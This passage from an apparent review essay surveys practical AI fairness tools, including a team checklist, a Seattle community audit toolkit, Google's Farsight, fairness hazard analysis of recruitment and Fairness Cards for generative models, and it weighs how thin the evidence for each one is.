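Madaio and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations about how teams adapt the checklist. Three had used it, and the others described how they would. They had to decide which items applied, turn them into tasks and find someone to do them. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "what do I do about that?" Most thought project managers should adapt the checklist, but many did not know who could declare an item complete. One wanted to avoid "review fatigue" by adding fairness to the existing privacy review, but this could reduce fairness to a minor part of privacy.

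Participants thought the discussions themselves were valuable. A data science manager who had used another ethics checklist said that early conversations saved time later. If someone asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to its earlier decision that it needed these variables to measure disparities. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence is the opinions of people who were willing to spend an hour discussing fairness. Neither study compared the products of teams that used the checklist with those of teams that didn't.

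### A toolkit for residents

In *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) describe a toolkit they made in Seattle for people who want to challenge a system from outside and have little use for a developer's checklist. A 2017 city law required officials to list their surveillance technologies, report on the effects of each and invite public comment before the city council considered whether to approve it. Residents could therefore question officials, but they needed to know what to ask.

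The researchers worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, a Muslim civil rights group and an organisation that preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans. They first planned a tool for city government, but after talking to these partners they decided to make it for activists instead. They also paid three panels of activists, who worked on racial justice, immigrants' rights and the rights of formerly incarcerated people, to criticise drafts. In response, they shortened the toolkit and focused it more on harm.

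The ACLU of Washington (2020) announced the release of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit in May 2020. The toolkit contains a definition of AI for policy debates, a flowchart for deciding whether a technology fits the definition, a worksheet for breaking a system into parts, and questions for officials and vendors. One question is whether the operator learns how accurate the system is. Residents can ask this without understanding machine learning, and they may learn more from the answer about how police will treat a false match than from the error rate alone.

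Katell and co-authors (2020), in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, concluded from the design work that many of the useful measures were not technical and that community groups gained most from local materials rather than "scalable" ones. They also warned that describing harm as bias makes more accurate data seem like the cure, which can distract people from asking whether to use a technology at all.

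The toolkit is less suited to cities without a law like Seattle's, because it relies on residents confronting officials directly, and there they may get no reply. The panels' comments are good evidence that activists improved the drafts, but they can't show whether the toolkit changed a council's decision. Researchers at Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which opened in May 2023, have since piloted impact assessments based in affected communities. They report that the pilots exposed flawed assumptions and helped to anticipate failures, though this is their own assessment.

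### Token and burdensome participation

Domínguez Hernández and Galanos warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to look responsible. They cite *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper by Mona Sloane and co-authors. They also warn that participation can burden marginalised groups by requiring them to keep explaining their lives to researchers and officials.

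It can be hard to tell whether participation is token. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients influenced Smart Check's variables but could not stop the project.

The burden on participants can also grow quickly. Suppose 30 city departments each ask the same 15 benefit recipients to attend two three-hour meetings a year. Each would spend 180 hours a year in meetings, or about four and a half working weeks. Paying them, as the Seattle team paid its panels, is fair but doesn't give them any power over the result. A department could at least tell them beforehand which decisions are still open, including whether they can stop the project, and cancel the meetings if none are.

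### Farsight and early warnings

People without technical training can now make a prototype by writing instructions for a general language model. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight* at Google to help these users notice possible harms while they write. Farsight converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this list to find similar cases among news reports of AI failures. A language model then suggests how people might use the product, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. The user can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram and add others.

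Wang and colleagues first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote such prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing them, but none of the six without that expertise did.

The researchers then tested Farsight with 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying the possible harms of a prompt on their own. They also rated Farsight as more useful and easier to use than existing resources, and said it made them think more about users and indirect effects. The test of what participants could do unaided is stronger evidence than their ratings. However, the version in the study did not help participants remove the harms they recognised.

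Farsight can also show only part of the context. News reports cover failures that somebody noticed, and a language model may have little information about a particular clinic or school. Users who know the setting can add what is missing, but others may assume the generated list is complete.

### Hazards in a whole hiring process

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that safety engineers use to find dangers early in a design. Analysts draw a diagram of the whole process, including the people, software and decisions. They check each step for ways it could lead to unfair treatment, rate each hazard by impact and likelihood (a likely hazard with moderate impact is a medium-high risk), and propose changes to the process. If the organisation can justify treating people differently, the analysts record the reason and leave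 the step unchanged.

The researchers applied the method to recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a Swiss university school with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting 27% of the elements in its recruitment process, and 14 at the school, affecting 17%.

Only four of the 29 hazards concerned AI. Others included tired reviewers, job descriptions that favoured a particular candidate and unadvertised posts. A fairness toolkit would have missed most of them, which supports the argument that an auditor has to look beyond the model. In one unusual AI hazard, the school used a language model to write interview questions, which might give an advantage to candidates who practised with the same model.

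Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes. Together they found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school, but only seven and six of these, respectively, were found by both. This overlap gives a rough idea of how many they missed. At the manufacturer, one analyst found 9 and the other 13. If they worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to spot, the expected total is 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17, so they missed about two. At the school, where they found 9 and 11, the same calculation gives 9 × 11 / 6 = 16.5, so they missed two or three. The true numbers are probably higher, because some hazards are harder to see than others. The school's staff raised another concern, about personnel decisions made outside the official process.

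Three human resources staff, one from the manufacturer and two from the school, reviewed the results. They found most of the hazards realistic but corrected some. For example, the analysts had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that recruitment followed the rules, but a manager said that this was her job. The manufacturer's director agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal for the company. Dourish's interactional view of context would predict such corrections, since the analysts learned which facts mattered by talking to the people involved.

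The reviewers said the analysis had made them think about neglected risks. But no job applicants took part, and Broccia and colleagues did not measure whether hiring became fairer. They also left it to later work to examine whether the risk ratings are reliable.

### Measuring and reporting on generative models

A generative model can write both stories and reference letters, so there is often no single decision to compare between groups. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) propose that evaluators first specify the benefit or harm at stake, and which factors justify a difference and which don't.

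Take an AI assistant that drafts job application letters. The benefit, *b*, is the quality of the letter. A factor that justifies a difference, *d*, might be the applicant's experience, and one that doesn't, *s*, might be the applicant's sex. If *F* is the distribution of letter quality, the assistant is fair when

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

for every level of *d* and every pair of values *s* and *s*′. Men and women with five years' experience should therefore get letters with the same spread of quality, while someone with ten years' experience may get a better one. The approach is compatible with difference awareness, because evaluators can treat a group characteristic as a legitimate reason for a difference when the task makes it relevant.

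The hard part is deciding how to classify each factor. A weaker letter for a mother returning to work may be fair if her career break counts as lack of experience, but it is evidence of bias if the break counts as an arbitrary factor. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not settle such disagreements. It still improves on a benchmark that leaves the choice unstated, because it helps people see exactly what they disagree about.

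Even when evaluators agree on the harm, their results can depend on the task they test. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted texts containing stereotyped keywords and considered a simple rule that flags the model if the share exceeds 5% for any of the four groups:

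| What the model wrote | Highest share for any group | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | Yes |
| Continuation of a story | 23% | Yes |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% | Yes |
| Human resources memo | 4% | No |

Each percentage comes from 200 texts, so the difference between 4% and 6.5% is only five texts and could be chance. The result for stories is too large to be chance. An evaluator who tested only stories would have flagged the model for all four groups, and one who tested only memos would have flagged it for none.

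These results are better understood as applying to different uses of the same model, although Vladimirova and colleagues call them opposite verdicts on it. A company that wants a model to write memos should test it on memos. A high share for all four groups is also evidence of stereotyped writing, which is a different problem from treating one group worse than another.

One proposed remedy is a Fairness Card, a document that developers and researchers would publish with any claim about a generative model's fairness. It would state which harms and groups they tested, which prompts they used, how they scored the answers and how they counted refusals. For example, if a chatbot refuses 20% of requests about one religion and 2% of those about another, but answers the rest equally well, an evaluator who discards refusals would find no difference in how it treats the two religions.

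Vladimirova and colleagues expect critics to dismiss the card as box-checking. They reply that it standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open. They admit that a developer could still pick flattering prompts, but others could at least see which ones. Their two completed example cards show that the form is usable, but not that its readers make better decisions.

### Starting from the rules of the setting

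Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that new principles and tools for AI can themselves encourage developers to ignore context. These principles and tools make AI seem like a new ethical domain, although the fields where people use it, such as medicine, journalism and aid work, already have their own rules.

Mussgnug extends the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum argued that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a new technology deserves scrutiny when it breaks them. For example, patients expect therapists to keep their conversations private, so a mental health chatbot company that shares users' conversations for marketing violates an established norm.

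Mussgnug applies the same test to professional standards. Psychiatrists rule out other conditions before they make a diagnosis, but a model that predicts depression from statistical patterns may not include this step. Experts who measure poverty are expected to validate their measures and explain their limits. Developers who estimate poverty from satellite images often do neither, so aid may go to the wrong places.

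Under this approach, a developer would first find out what a profession already requires, and would have to justify any departure. Requiring this justification is reasonable when a rule reflects lessons from past failures, and the approach is practical because many of the rules already exist. Mussgnug concedes that established norms can be harmful. The approach would be much less useful where ordinary practice is the source of the injustice, as it was when hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

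### Evidence and the case for partial tools

Farsight is the only tool with a measured effect on what its users can do. The evidence for the fairness checklist, the Seattle toolkit and fairness hazard analysis comes mainly from people who helped to design them or gave feedback, most of it favourable. The three dilemmas, the measurement framework and Mussgnug's proposal rest on argument. None of this evidence shows that a tool led to fairer treatment of the people a system affects. By contrast, the developer of the hospital algorithm could show on past records that a new label greatly reduced the bias in the algorithm's scores.

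The difference is partly due to what researchers can test. They can rerun a model on old records in a day, but to test a checklist they would have to follow many teams until their products were in use. If half of all products normally had a serious fairness fault and a checklist cut that to 30%, a trial would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few companies would let researchers randomly assign that many teams.

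Critics also say that tailored methods don't scale. Suppose a hazard analysis takes 40 hours and a company has 200 systems to examine each year. The analyses would take 8,000 hours a year, or between four and five full-time jobs. A large bank could afford that, while a start-up might have to limit the analysis to its riskiest product. However, some of the work can be reused. Broccia and colleagues found that hazards depended heavily on the organisation, but that similar remedies, such as independent review and structured evaluation, suited both organisations.

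The more serious objection is that a checklist can become the kind of formula that critics opposed. The usual reply is that a partial tool used early is better than a full critique that nobody uses. This is convincing when the alternative is to do nothing, as it was for the six Google employees who did not usually think about harms. A product's purpose is also easier to change at the prototype stage than after customers depend on it. But the reply fails if managers treat a completed form as proof that a product is fair and stop listening to objections.

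A company can find out whether its teams take the checklist seriously by recording how often it changes, delays or stops a product. If it has had no effect after 50 uses, the teams are probably filling it in as a formality.
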